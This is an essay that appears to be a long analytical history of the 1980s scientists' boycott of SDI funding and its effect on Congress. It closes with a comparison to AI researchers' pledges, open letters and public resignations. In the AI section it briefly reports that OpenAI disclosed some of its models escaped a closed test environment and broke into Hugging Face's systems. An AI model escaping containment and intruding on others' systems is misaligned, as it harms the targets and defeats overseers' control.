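Some critics thought the signers did not know enough. Arno Penzias of Bell Laboratories had shared a Nobel Prize with Robert Wilson, but Wilson signed the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement on SDI and Penzias refused. Penzias thought scientists should wait for the data. He called the statement "more polemic than science" and said it would be dishonest to lend his credentials to a position on a research programme he had not studied.

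Penzias was talking about that statement, but his objection also applies to the pledge, since many signers had presumably never studied lasers or battle-management software. They could reply that their case did not depend on unfinished research. The Soviets could respond to a defence by building more missiles and decoys, and anyone could see this problem without laser test results. The sponsors of the laboratory letter also feared that if scientists waited, SDI would soon be too big to stop.

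Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, became acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, a group that defended SDI. Martin Hoffert, who chaired the applied science department at New York University, spoke for the group. On 9 May 1986, he told a Senate subcommittee that opposing SDI hastily at such an early stage was "unscientific and unwise". He also said that a system to protect people from nuclear attack made good moral sense, and that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed.

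When the pledge had 6,500 signers, the committee had about 90 members, half of them physicists. Its small size roughly fit Kogut's prediction the previous autumn that few physicists would want to publicly support space-based defences, even if they were willing to work on them. But its members included John Wheeler, one of the best-known theorists in the country, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. Agnew knew far more about nuclear weapons than most of the signers did, so we can't tell from the numbers alone who was right.

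Some of the disagreement was about what SDI was for. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, complained that physicists wrongly thought the aim was a perfect defence, and said SDIO was looking for a better way to deter war. But Reagan had announced the more ambitious aim on television. The physicists also rejected the modest version, in both the Berkeley text and the laboratory letter, because they thought it would speed up the arms race. This was a judgement about Soviet behaviour, on which physicists had less authority than on lasers.

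*A Disquieting Refusal*, a dissenting editorial in The Harvard Crimson, argued that the boycott was undemocratic. It reminded the physicists that they were "scientists and not policymakers". If every technical elite refused to cooperate with elected leaders whenever it had moral or technical objections, it argued, democracy would become weak and free government ineffective. It also found some irony in members of a profession that had put a man on the moon saying that a shield was impossible. That comparison doesn't help its case much, because a missile shield, unlike a moon landing, has to work against an adversary trying to defeat it.

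The democratic objection is more serious, but it counts mainly against refusals that work by withholding labour. If the only people who can build a weapon all refuse, they in effect decide for everyone else. The Göttingen physicists came closer to that power than the American signers did. SDIO could still find willing researchers, and the signers said they hoped to persuade the public and Congress, who remained free to ignore them. Applying for SDI grants was also voluntary, so the government had to expect that some researchers would turn them down.

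Jack Ruina of MIT, who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, had a different worry. He was deeply concerned about SDI's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (Ruina), he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues over what research to do and whose money to take. He thought it proper for academics to judge the quality of one another's work, as they constantly do. But when they also judge which causes are just, he argued, even informal pressure can lead people to choose research for reasons other than academic merit.

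The pledge gave some grounds for this worry. By September 1985, 53 of the 73 faculty in the Illinois physics department had signed, so anyone there who sought SDI money would be doing something most of the department had publicly called wrong. Some of the signers might later vote on that person's promotion. A tenured professor could ignore this more easily than an assistant professor. Ballantyne, who had good reason to protect Cornell's grants, still saw no real threat to researchers who wanted to do SDI work.

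The Scientist's *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom*, a reply to Ruina, pointed out that research funds come from political decisions. It argued that scientists may resist such money and tell other scientists why, since they have no duty to accept "political money just because it comes as manna from heaven". But it agreed with Ruina that organised resistance on campus harmed academic life, adding only that a nuclear war would harm it more. This concedes a good deal, because the case for pressing one's colleagues then depends on being right about SDI.

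Mermin's argument is a better answer. Ruina wanted researchers to choose their sponsors without sending political messages, but Ionson had already said that their participation would influence Congress. A physicist who took the money was therefore sending a message even if he didn't want to, and his colleagues could reasonably tell him so. That justifies refusing the money and explaining the refusal to others, but not making life difficult for a junior colleague who has heard the explanation and still wants the grant.

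## What the boycott did to the Strategic Defense Initiative

In October 1986, when nearly 7,000 scientists had promised to refuse SDI money, Congress gave the programme about a third less than President Reagan had asked for. Congress had been cutting his requests since before the pledge existed, and its members had plenty of other reasons to do so, so the cut is weak evidence that the pledge affected funding. The pledge could also have hurt SDI more directly, by keeping scientists out of it, which is easier to check.

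### Did SDI run short of researchers?

In May 1986 James Ionson, who ran SDIO's university programme, told reporters that the boycott pledge would have no impact "whatsoever". Colonel Leon DeLorme, a spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the university office had received 3,000 unsolicited basic-research proposals since the start of 1986 and could afford to fund only a tenth of them. If so, the boycott could have driven away nine in ten applicants and still left enough proposals to use all the grant money.

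DeLorme's figure of 3,000 is somewhat suspect because the office had received roughly that many inquiries in 1985. A proposal takes weeks to write, far longer than an inquiry, so if he was reusing the old figure, there may have been considerably fewer serious applicants.

The number of proposals also doesn't show how good they were. Steve Nadis covered the boycott in *Science and the Military* (1988), a special issue of *Science for the People*, a magazine that campaigned against military research. He wrote that Ionson was originally ordered to "get the most brilliant minds in our country involved", but later claimed that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. In October 1987 Nadis asked an SDIO spokesman whether the programme now had to rely on less capable people, and the spokesman dismissed the question as hypothetical. Nadis's article was subtitled "How scientists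 are stopping SDI", so he was probably looking for embarrassing quotations.

Even so, SDI could have lost the best academic scientists without losing much labour, because universities did little of the work. In the same issue, Robert Krinsky put SDI's payments to universities at $24 million in 1985, $133.4 million in 1986 and $101.3 million in 1987. Those sums were roughly 1.5, 4 and 3 percent of what Congress appropriated for SDI. Krinsky's figures are in 1982 dollars, so the true shares were slightly higher, but they probably never passed 5 percent. Companies and government laboratories did most of the rest, and their employees found it hardest to sign the pledge.

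SDI's university funding fell by about a quarter in 1987, while its total budget grew by 14 percent. Either a successful boycott or a shortage of money could explain this, since SDIO was getting far less than it had planned for and was dropping many kinds of projects. The shortage seems the more likely explanation if even a fraction of DeLorme's queue was real.

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of SDIO told Physics Today that very little SDI research was basic. Formally, he was right. The Pentagon sorts research into numbered categories that start with basic research, and Krinsky noted that everything Ionson's office funded at universities was classified as advanced development, two categories further along. Yet DeLorme had described the proposals to that office as basic research, and some of the work does sound like it. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that the Cornell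 electrical engineer J. R. Shealy used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals and didn't think of the work as related to shooting down missiles. Cornell was one of the two universities where the boycott began.

Ionson's claim that most signers worked in irrelevant fields was probably true, but some people with relevant skills did refuse. Nadis found a University of Arizona physicist, Harrison Barrett, who was giving up optical computing after 20 years because the military was so interested in it. An MIT professor and missile expert turned down SDI money, though reluctantly, because other funding was scarce. Sarah Tasker, a physics student at MIT, left a project on free-electron lasers, which SDI officials considered the centrepiece of their programme. But Tasker was an undergraduate and left before the pledge began, and Nadis did not identify any part of SDI that was delayed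 by a lack of such people.

A shortage of money, by contrast, visibly changed SDI. According to Physics Today's *SDI* (1987), General Abrahamson, SDIO's director, told a House committee that losing even $1 billion from the 1987 budget would have "a major, major impact". A staff report for three Democratic senators counted almost half of SDI's projects as restructured or reduced by May 1986. Managers shelved space-based lasers and scaled back the railgun, which was meant to fire projectiles at missiles. Officials had a motive to complain about Congress and none to admit that a boycott was hurting them, so their silence about staffing proves little. But the small university share and the surplus of applicants both suggest that the boycott had almost no effect on SDI's labour supply, so if the pledge slowed SDI at all, it did so through Congress.

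### The budget

Physics Today compared what the Defense and Energy Departments requested for SDI with what Congress granted. It also listed what the two departments had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech of March 1983. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Planned before the speech | Requested for SDI | Appropriated | Cut from request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
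| 1985 | 1,737 | 2,001 | 1,621 | 19% |
| 1986 | 2,097 | 4,010 | 3,109 | 22% |
| 1987 | 2,546 | 5,406 | 3,530 | 35% |

The American fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so Congress made the fiscal 1985 cut in 1984, months before anyone at Cornell or Illinois had drafted a petition.

Most of the 1986 cut was also proposed before the pledge could have affected it. In early June 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Support Seen Eroding* reported that a Senate committee had already cut $800 million from the president's request. Senator Sam Nunn admitted that SDI was still winning its votes, but said that if you gave it "the old sniff test" there was a lot of unease about it. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright began circulating their petition among the Cornell faculty about a week later. Congress eventually cut $963 million from the Pentagon's part of the request.

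Congress was clearly less generous in 1987, when it increased SDI's money by only 14 percent after nearly doubling it in 1986. If it had cut the 1987 request by the same 22 percent as before, SDI would have received about $4.2 billion, some $660 million more than it got. That difference is a rough upper limit on what the pledge could have cost the programme that year. The limit is generous because it attributes the whole difference to the pledge, although other things had changed since 1985 and Congress may simply have balked at a much bigger request.

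(Other accounts give different figures for the same cut. Scribner, in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast*, has Congress reducing $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, but he seems to have compared the Pentagon's request alone with the appropriation for both departments.)

Even after the largest cut, SDI had more than twice as much money as in 1985. It also had nearly $1 billion more than the two departments had planned, before Reagan's speech, to spend on missile defence in 1987. The signers had hoped to persuade Congress not to support the programme, but Congress was still expanding it, though more slowly than the president wanted.

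### Other reasons to cut

Several of the events often used to explain SDI's troubles happened too late to affect the 1987 budget, which Congress passed in October 1986. That November, some of SDI's supporters lost their seats to avowed opponents. The fight over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty peaked in 1987, when the White House pushed a new reading of the treaty that would have permitted more testing. According to the reference site American Foreign Relations, this united the Democrats and the Joint Chiefs of Staff behind the old reading. These events help explain why Scribner expected Congress to cut the 1988 request from $5.4 billion to $3.9 billion or less, but they can't explain the 35 percent cut for 1987.

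Other causes were in place by 1986. Robert Park of APS told the society's meeting that April that the country faced "severe budgetary restraint at home". In September 1985 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had warned that funding SDI as the Pentagon wanted would mean settling for immature technologies in the early 1990s. SDI officials told the Senate Appropriations Committee that putting the system into space might take as many as 2,000 shuttle launches. NASA, which had lost the shuttle Challenger in January 1986, hoped to reach 16 launches a year, a rate at which 2,000 launches would have taken 125 years.

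In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter objecting that SDI's budget was growing faster than its technology was advancing. That August, the Senate narrowly rejected two attempts to limit the budget. J. Bennett Johnston, a Louisiana Democrat, proposed holding SDI to $3.24 billion, but the Senate set his amendment aside by 50 votes to 49 (Voteview, *Key Vote 99th Congress > Senate > Vote 557*). On the same day, he and James Exon of Nebraska proposed $3.56 billion and lost by 49 to 50 (Voteview, *99th Congress > Senate > Vote 558*).

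With margins this narrow, anything that moved one more senator would have changed the result. But the result mattered less than it seems. A week later the House voted 239 to 176 to authorise about $3.1 billion for the two departments together, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 739*. Congress eventually settled on $3.53 billion, very near the amount the Senate had rejected.

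The opponents had 49 signatures in May and 49 votes in August, which suggests that few senators changed sides over the summer, though some of the names may have differed. The campaign's busiest months in Washington fell in this period. The organisers held their press conference on 13 May, and the scientists at industrial and government laboratories addressed their open letter to Congress on 19 June. The totals show no sign that either converted senators in time for the vote, but the pledge had been circulating for nearly a year by then and may have influenced them earlier.

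### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society took no part in the boycott, but in April 1987 it published a long study of directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the panel. In 1985 a critic had complained that the scientists were pronouncing on treaties and Soviet policy without answering specific scientific points, and Physics Today had pointed to this study as the reply.

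The panel concluded that scientists had made too little progress to judge whether such weapons could ever work as part of a missile defence, and that finding out would take at least a decade of intensive research. Gwynne reported in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* that these findings cast doubt on recent decisions to move quickly towards deploying a simple system.

SDI's supporters replied that the panel had looked at the wrong weapons. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* objected that it had ignored kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it and which SDIO could deploy much sooner. The paper added that SDI researchers had long known the ten-year estimate. Both points are fair, but the second is also a large concession, because lasers and particle beams had been a great part of SDI's appeal.

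Three of SDI's scientific defenders, Seitz, Wood and Canavan, went further and accused the panel of technical errors. The Heritage Foundation's *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* gives spinning missiles as an example. A spinning missile is harder to burn through, but the three argued that it would need stronger walls and a complete redesign, and would carry less, for a very small gain. Such an objection might change an estimate of how powerful a laser has to be, but it doesn't show that anyone knew how to build that laser.

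The study claimed less than the signers, who had called SDI a programme "of dubious scientific validity". The panel said that nobody could yet tell, which is fairly close to Arno Penzias's advice to wait for the data. Yet Scribner counted the study among the "staggering body blows" that SDI suffered in a single year. The study's caution probably helped, because a senator could quote it without defending a boycott.

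### What members of Congress said about the pledge

The best evidence for a signal effect would be a member of Congress who changed sides and cited the pledge as a reason. Nadis's article makes the fullest case for the boycott's influence, and it includes no such member, though some people in it come close.

Nadis quoted Johnston as saying that he knew of no recent programme that had caused so much concern among scientists and engineers "at all levels", and that they "tore the veil of hype" from SDI. Representative George Brown of California called the protest the third major uprising of American scientists against a weapons policy, after the campaigns against atmospheric nuclear tests in the 1950s and missile defences in the 1960s. John Kogut, one of the organisers, said that the pledge had been read into the *Congressional Record* and that he and his colleagues regularly briefed members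 of Congress. Nadis also wrote that some unnamed congressional aides considered the boycott the biggest thing so far in the debate on SDI. Another aide said "it all adds up" but could not say how much the boycott had contributed on its own.

Most of these people already opposed SDI or worked for those who did, and politicians readily praise whoever agrees with them. Nadis also gives protests in general too much credit. He wrote that the Göttingen physicists had "completely killed" a West German bomb project, when the government had denied having one. General Abrahamson is a more interesting witness because he had every reason to play the boycott down. In the autumn of 1985 he dismissed SDI's opponents as a few diehards. A year later he admitted that they were signing people up, that this was "having a lot of impact", and that he would very much have liked many of the people signing to support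 SDI. He was worried about their opinions, but apparently not about a shortage of staff.

Johnston explained his position at more length after the Cold War, in Physics Today's *Senator Bennett Johnston Talks About Physicists in Politics* (1996). Asked whether he had sought scientists' advice on SDI, he said he had talked to a lot of them. He had no philosophical objection to a shield, but opposed SDI because of its cost. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, had proposed that a defence was worth building only if shooting down an additional missile cost less than the Soviets would spend to build one, and Johnston thought SDI failed this test by a factor of ten. He did not mention the pledge, and he named three eminent physicists, Leon Lederman, Burton Richter and Wolfgang Panofsky, as his tutors in physics.

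The same interview shows that a scientist's public opposition can matter a lot. Johnston had fought hard for the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. He recalled bitterly that the Nobel laureate Philip Anderson had spoken against it and that opponents cited his remarks "time and time again". Anderson had also signed the SDI pledge, but his influence on the accelerator debate came from his public statements and involved no refusal to work.

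Johnston and Daniel Evans, a Republican from Washington state, sent every senator the laboratory scientists' open letter, which by then had over 2,100 signatures. They remarked that it would have been far easier for these people "to sign nothing, to say nothing". The letter is the only scientists' protest that Johnston is known to have sent to the whole Senate, and it wasn't a refusal either. It and the pledge reached Washington within weeks of each other and made many of the same points, so it is hard to attribute an effect to one rather than the other.

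The pledge most likely gave existing critics a useful argument. Gronlund said that the boycott, together with all the other bad publicity, made it easier for them to make their case, and the evidence supports that limited claim.

### What physicists and the public thought

Because a petition records only the views of those who sign it, the Union of Concerned Scientists hired a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates, to find out what physicists in general thought. Hart drew 549 names at random from the 1985 APS membership directory and interviewed each person by telephone for about 25 minutes. The Union, which opposed SDI, published the results in March 1986, and Physics Today reported them.

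| Question | More favourable to SDI | Less favourable to SDI |
|---|---|---|
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction? | 29% no | 54% yes |
| Should the United States deploy it? | 23% yes | 62% no |
| Should it test SDI systems? | 43% yes | 49% no |
| Should it do basic laboratory research on SDI? | 77% yes | 21% no |
| Could the Soviets develop effective countermeasures? | 11% no | 83% yes |

The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about four points, so the physicists were almost evenly split on testing. Two-thirds thought it improbable that SDI could protect the whole population, but more physicists thought a defence could probably protect hardened targets such as missile silos than did not.

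More than three-quarters of physicists wanted laboratory research on SDI to go ahead, but the signers had refused SDI money even for that. A person can favour research and still refuse to do it, especially if taking the money looks like an endorsement. But most physicists wanted roughly what the laboratory scientists had asked for, a research programme with no deployment, so anyone who inferred from the pledge that most wanted to end SDI would have been wrong.

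William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, conducted a much less careful poll that spring. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States, and 530 replied, with 461 against SDI and 20 for it. His letter began by calling the programme "doomed to failure", and he made clear that he intended to use the results to persuade Congress, as he had done years before in a campaign against supersonic airliners. An editor at the magazine *Public Opinion* said that she would never print such a poll. The ratio is worthless as an estimate of what the Academy thought, but even if every member who didn't reply supported SDI, nearly a third of those polled opposed it.

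The public was harder to persuade. In January 1985, before the pledge, CBS News and the *New York Times* asked Americans whether a Star Wars system could work. Sixty-two percent said yes and 23 percent said no. In November, with the pledge on more than 40 campuses, the figures were 58 and 27 percent. The four-point shift may be chance, and if it was real, the boycott was only one of many things people had heard about SDI that year.

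These polls were taken too early to measure any effect of the May 1986 press conference. But Gronlund later spoke at a conference of almost 300 peace activists in Texas and found that fewer than half had heard of the boycott, so most voters surely hadn't either.

### What a signature showed

Anderson and Kogut signed the same text for different reasons, and anyone who read the list of signers had to guess which claims each person was endorsing. Anderson told reporters, in remarks printed by The Press, that he wanted the public to know "the scientific community does not think this will work", a technical judgement that physicists had some authority to make. Kogut's overriding reason was the danger of nuclear war, which depends largely on how Soviet and American leaders would behave.

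In its ethics case on the pledge, APS asks students how far a signer may rely on other people's expertise. Scientists rely on each other constantly, and a particle theorist could reasonably trust a colleague who had studied lasers. But the 7,000 signatures then represent far fewer than 7,000 independent assessments. If most of a department relied on the same two or three experts, the other signatures added little to the technical case.

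SDI's defenders thought the scientists' opposition was purely political. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in *The Politics of Some Scientists* that the critics "weren't giving scientific opinion". *The scientists' opposition to SDI*, a University of Southern California dissertation, makes the charge more carefully. According to its abstract, many American scientists had believed since the earlier missile-defence debates that peace depended on both sides remaining vulnerable. They therefore did not want a working shield, and they chose pessimistic technical assumptions to show that it would fail.

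Hart's poll offers some evidence on this but doesn't settle it. Simple hostility to Reagan or to weapons doesn't explain the opposition well, because 47 percent of the physicists approved of his general performance, and more approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber. Their answer about missile silos shows that they didn't think every kind of defence was hopeless. But 61 percent chose arms-control negotiations as the best way to reduce the threat of nuclear war, as the dissertation would predict. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew most about SDI. Knowledge may have led to opposition, or opponents may have read more about SDI because they opposed it.

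Most signers probably held both kinds of belief and never had to separate them. This weakened the pledge as expert testimony. A legislator who wanted to know whether lasers could destroy missiles would have learned more from the APS study than from the pledge, however many people signed it. The pledge did show that thousands of researchers objected strongly enough to promise publicly to turn down a sponsor with billions of dollars.

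### The Soviet Union and the price of success

The signers had to consider that SDI might be doing some good. *Physics Today*, hardly a champion of the programme, wrote in January 1987 that it had helped bring Mikhail Gorbachev to negotiate at Geneva in November 1985 and at Reykjavik the following October. Michael Mandelbaum and Strobe Talbott argued in *Foreign Affairs* that SDI had "undoubtedly played an important part" in making the Soviet leaders rethink their nuclear strategy. The Soviets feared a race in high technology that most observers expected the Americans to win. If this is right, each sign that Congress was losing interest weakened the American negotiating position, and a boycott that cut the budget would have weakened it too.

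The argument needs someone willing to trade, however. At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered enormous reductions in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Joseph Nye of Harvard accepted that the threat of SDI had pushed the Soviets towards an agreement, but he pointed out that the United States could benefit only if it was flexible about the programme. Some of the officials in charge were not. (James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, was glad of the refusal, because he thought the deal would have wrecked the defence of Europe. In his view SDI had saved the Americans "from our own folly".)

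Later events make the boycott look less harmful. Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to SDI as a condition for other agreements, and in December 1987 he and Reagan signed the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. *American Foreign Relations*, following the journalist Frances FitzGerald, attributes Gorbachev's change of mind partly to news from Washington about the state of SDI research and partly to advice from the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Soviet officials had come to share the American scientists' scepticism about lasers in space, although they still worried about a breakthrough. On this account, SDI's weakness helped produce the treaty, and the people who publicized it did no harm and may have done some good.

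Both accounts could be partly true. Fear of SDI may have led Gorbachev to negotiate, and doubts about it may have let him sign. Either way, how much the boycott contributed depends on how much it affected SDI. Someone who thinks the pledge barely affected Congress can't also blame it for greatly weakening the American bargaining position.

### SDI after Reagan

Lakoff and York predicted in 1989 that SDI would not long survive Reagan's presidency as the high-priority programme he had wanted, because it depended so heavily on him. They were right, though it took a few years. By 1988 the Joint Chiefs had put SDI through the Pentagon's ordinary procedure for buying weapons, which required SDI's managers to state what the system could accomplish. The managers had mostly theoretical components to show, and the reviewers sent the system back for more laboratory research.

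The managers then turned to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would each find and ram a Soviet warhead. By the summer of 1990, according to *Time*, Congress had appropriated $20.2 billion for SDI over seven years. The House proposed $3 billion for the next year, almost $2 billion less than President Bush had requested. *Time* attributed the wider cuts in military spending to the federal deficit and the fading Soviet threat. SDI's critics in Congress also complained that its managers were skimping on tests in their hurry to put something into orbit. *Time*'s story does not mention the scientists' pledge, which was by then four or five years old.

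Congress still supported some missile defence, and in 1991 it passed the Missile Defense Act, which aimed to deploy ground-based interceptors. But in July 1992 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to delay even those, to cut SDI's funding, and to nearly end research on space-based interceptors, as the Heritage Foundation reported with dismay in *The Senate Armed Services Committee's About Face on the Missile Defense Act*.

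Les Aspin had led the House committee that cut SDI in 1990. In May 1993, as President Clinton's defense secretary, he renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization and gave priority to ground-based defenses, mainly against shorter-range missiles. Reagan's plan for a shield in space ended before anyone had built any part of it. Spending continued under the new name, and two years later Johnston was still complaining to Physics Today about "this mad program".

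## What AI researchers have pledged, and who has left

AI researchers have a pledge much like the one against SDI, but it covers only one type of weapon. Most of the field's later statements ask governments or companies to act, and don't commit signatories to stopping their own work. The firmest objections to building the most capable systems have come from individuals who resigned, as Rotblat did, but who, unlike him, explained publicly why they were leaving.

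### Autonomous weapons and Project Maven

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human deciding on each attack. The signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. About 2,400 people and some 160 organisations signed at the launch. The signers included Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind.

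This was a full pledge of non-participation, but most signers gave up very little by making it. A university researcher working on machine translation, for example, had probably never been offered weapons work, much like the particle theorists who refused SDI money. Several countries have continued to develop autonomous weapons since then, and there is no sign that a shortage of willing researchers has held them back.

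Google's staff faced a more concrete decision the same year, over the company's contract to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". The signers did not promise to stop work, but about a dozen employees resigned over Maven, according to a Gizmodo report that May.

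Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine engineers in Google's cloud division had taken the rarer step of refusing to build an "air gap", a security feature that isolates a customer's computers from other networks. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military contracts, and managers postponed it. The feature wasn't AI, but this is about as clear a case of conscientious refusal as the technology industry offers, because the engineers refused, without resigning, to do work their employer wanted done.

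Google gave way in early June, when the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons, and on surveillance that violated international norms.

The SDI boycotters never won anything so definite. They had to persuade Congress, while Google's staff had to persuade a few executives who depended on them, over a contract that was small by Google's standards. Those executives heard about the petition, the resignations and the engineers' refusal within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

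The concession lasted less than seven years. Other contractors continued work on Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the exclusion of weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the change. He had not strictly broken his own pledge, which was narrower than Google's and covers only weapons that kill without a human decision. In April 2026 Google announced a classified contract with the Pentagon, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. The protesters of 2018 had won a company policy, which Google could revise once it cared more about military customers than about another protest.

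### Statements that ask others to act

Researchers who worry about AI in general have mostly signed statements that contain no promise. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. No major laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company four months later. This broke no promise, because the letter called for everyone to pause but did not commit any signer to do so.

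The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed in October 2025. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The statement is a petition to governments. An engineer at an AI company could sign it and keep working there without contradicting himself, because he might think that a ban would help only if it stopped his competitors too. Almost a year later, Senator Bernie Sanders was still working to introduce a bill in Congress to pause AI development.

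*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was signed by workers at companies that build frontier AI systems, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. A week earlier OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, report that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms. A day later the number of signers had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

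The signers requested that Washington back work with other countries on the technical methods and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated development meant AI systems taking over the work of designing their successors, and the signers feared that such systems might advance faster than people could understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down now, and they did not promise to stop anything themselves. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", though they wanted to be able to have one later.

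No one on the staff of a nuclear weapons laboratory sponsored the laboratory scientists' letter of 1986, whereas the signers of the 2026 letter included leaders of AI companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed with several of his co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI laboratory. Their signatures probably made the letter more persuasive in Washington, since executives rarely ask for help slowing their own industry. But their support also meant that the letter put little pressure on employers. Anthropic publicly welcomed it, and had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI work.

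The signers turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. An individual employee could say much the same about refusing to work. A conditional pledge is meant to address this problem by binding people only once enough others have signed, but none of these texts is one.

### Leike, Sharma and Coxon

Several well-known AI researchers have quit and publicly explained why. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Richard Ruquist had left an SDI contractor so that he, too, could speak freely.

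Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI in April 2024 had a more measurable effect, changing how the company treated people who left, though not how it built AI. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising it. He expected to lose shares that he estimated made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, and he kept his. In June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risks.

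Three other resignations make a useful comparison because they were all public, and each drew a very different amount of attention.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | OpenAI, May 2024 | Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Field of work | Control of future AI systems | Safeguards | Training of new models |
| Complaint | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI companies were "gambling with our lives" |
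| Known cost | No public figure | No public figure | All his Anthropic shares |
| Views of the post on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in two days | Over 150 million within days |

Leike had helped to lead OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much cleverer than people. His specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". OpenAI dissolved the team and, before the end of the month, set up a safety committee of its board. By then Leike had joined Anthropic to do similar work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned the same week as Leike and soon founded a company to build superintelligence safely. Neither man had refused to work for a company developing advanced AI.

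Sharma's letter is harder to use as evidence about AI companies, because he wrote about several connected world crises and AI was only one of them. The letter is not known to have changed anything at Anthropic.

Coxon is closer to a conscientious refuser than Leike or Sharma, because he withdrew his labour from the activity he objected to. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. Leike and Sharma had worked on safety, so when they left, the companies lost people whose job was to make AI less dangerous. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post of 8 September, in which he said that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

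In an interview the next day, though, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors. According to Axios' *Scoop*, he expected it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So his resignation reveals less inside information than its reception might suggest. He mostly reported what people at the companies believed, and made a prediction, whereas Leike reported what had happened to his own team.

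Coxon's colleagues confirmed the part of his account about beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, writes that this support from current staff set the resignation apart from earlier ones. One employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon "took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Hirschman had worried that exit would weaken voice, but Coxon's exit, at least for a few weeks, encouraged the people who stayed to speak.

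Coxon was easier to believe because he left Anthropic before he owned any of its shares. Employees had to stay for six months to own any, and he left two months short. He told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which answered the common suspicion that warnings about the power of AI are advertising. But he still had shares in OpenAI, a company he had accused of gambling with people's lives, and they might soon be worth a fortune. At an event at Stanford in November, he called them "blood money" and admitted that he was keeping them anyway because he liked money. After some ridicule he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, as The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports.

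The enormous reach of his post is weak evidence that he had a better argument than Leike or Sharma. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same before, and attributes the post's greater reach largely to timing. Americans had turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned, and by September 64 percent of respondents in one poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. The Hugging Face attack had also given the public a recent example of AI systems escaping control. Posts that spread quickly can also spread further because people keep seeing them, whether or not they are true.

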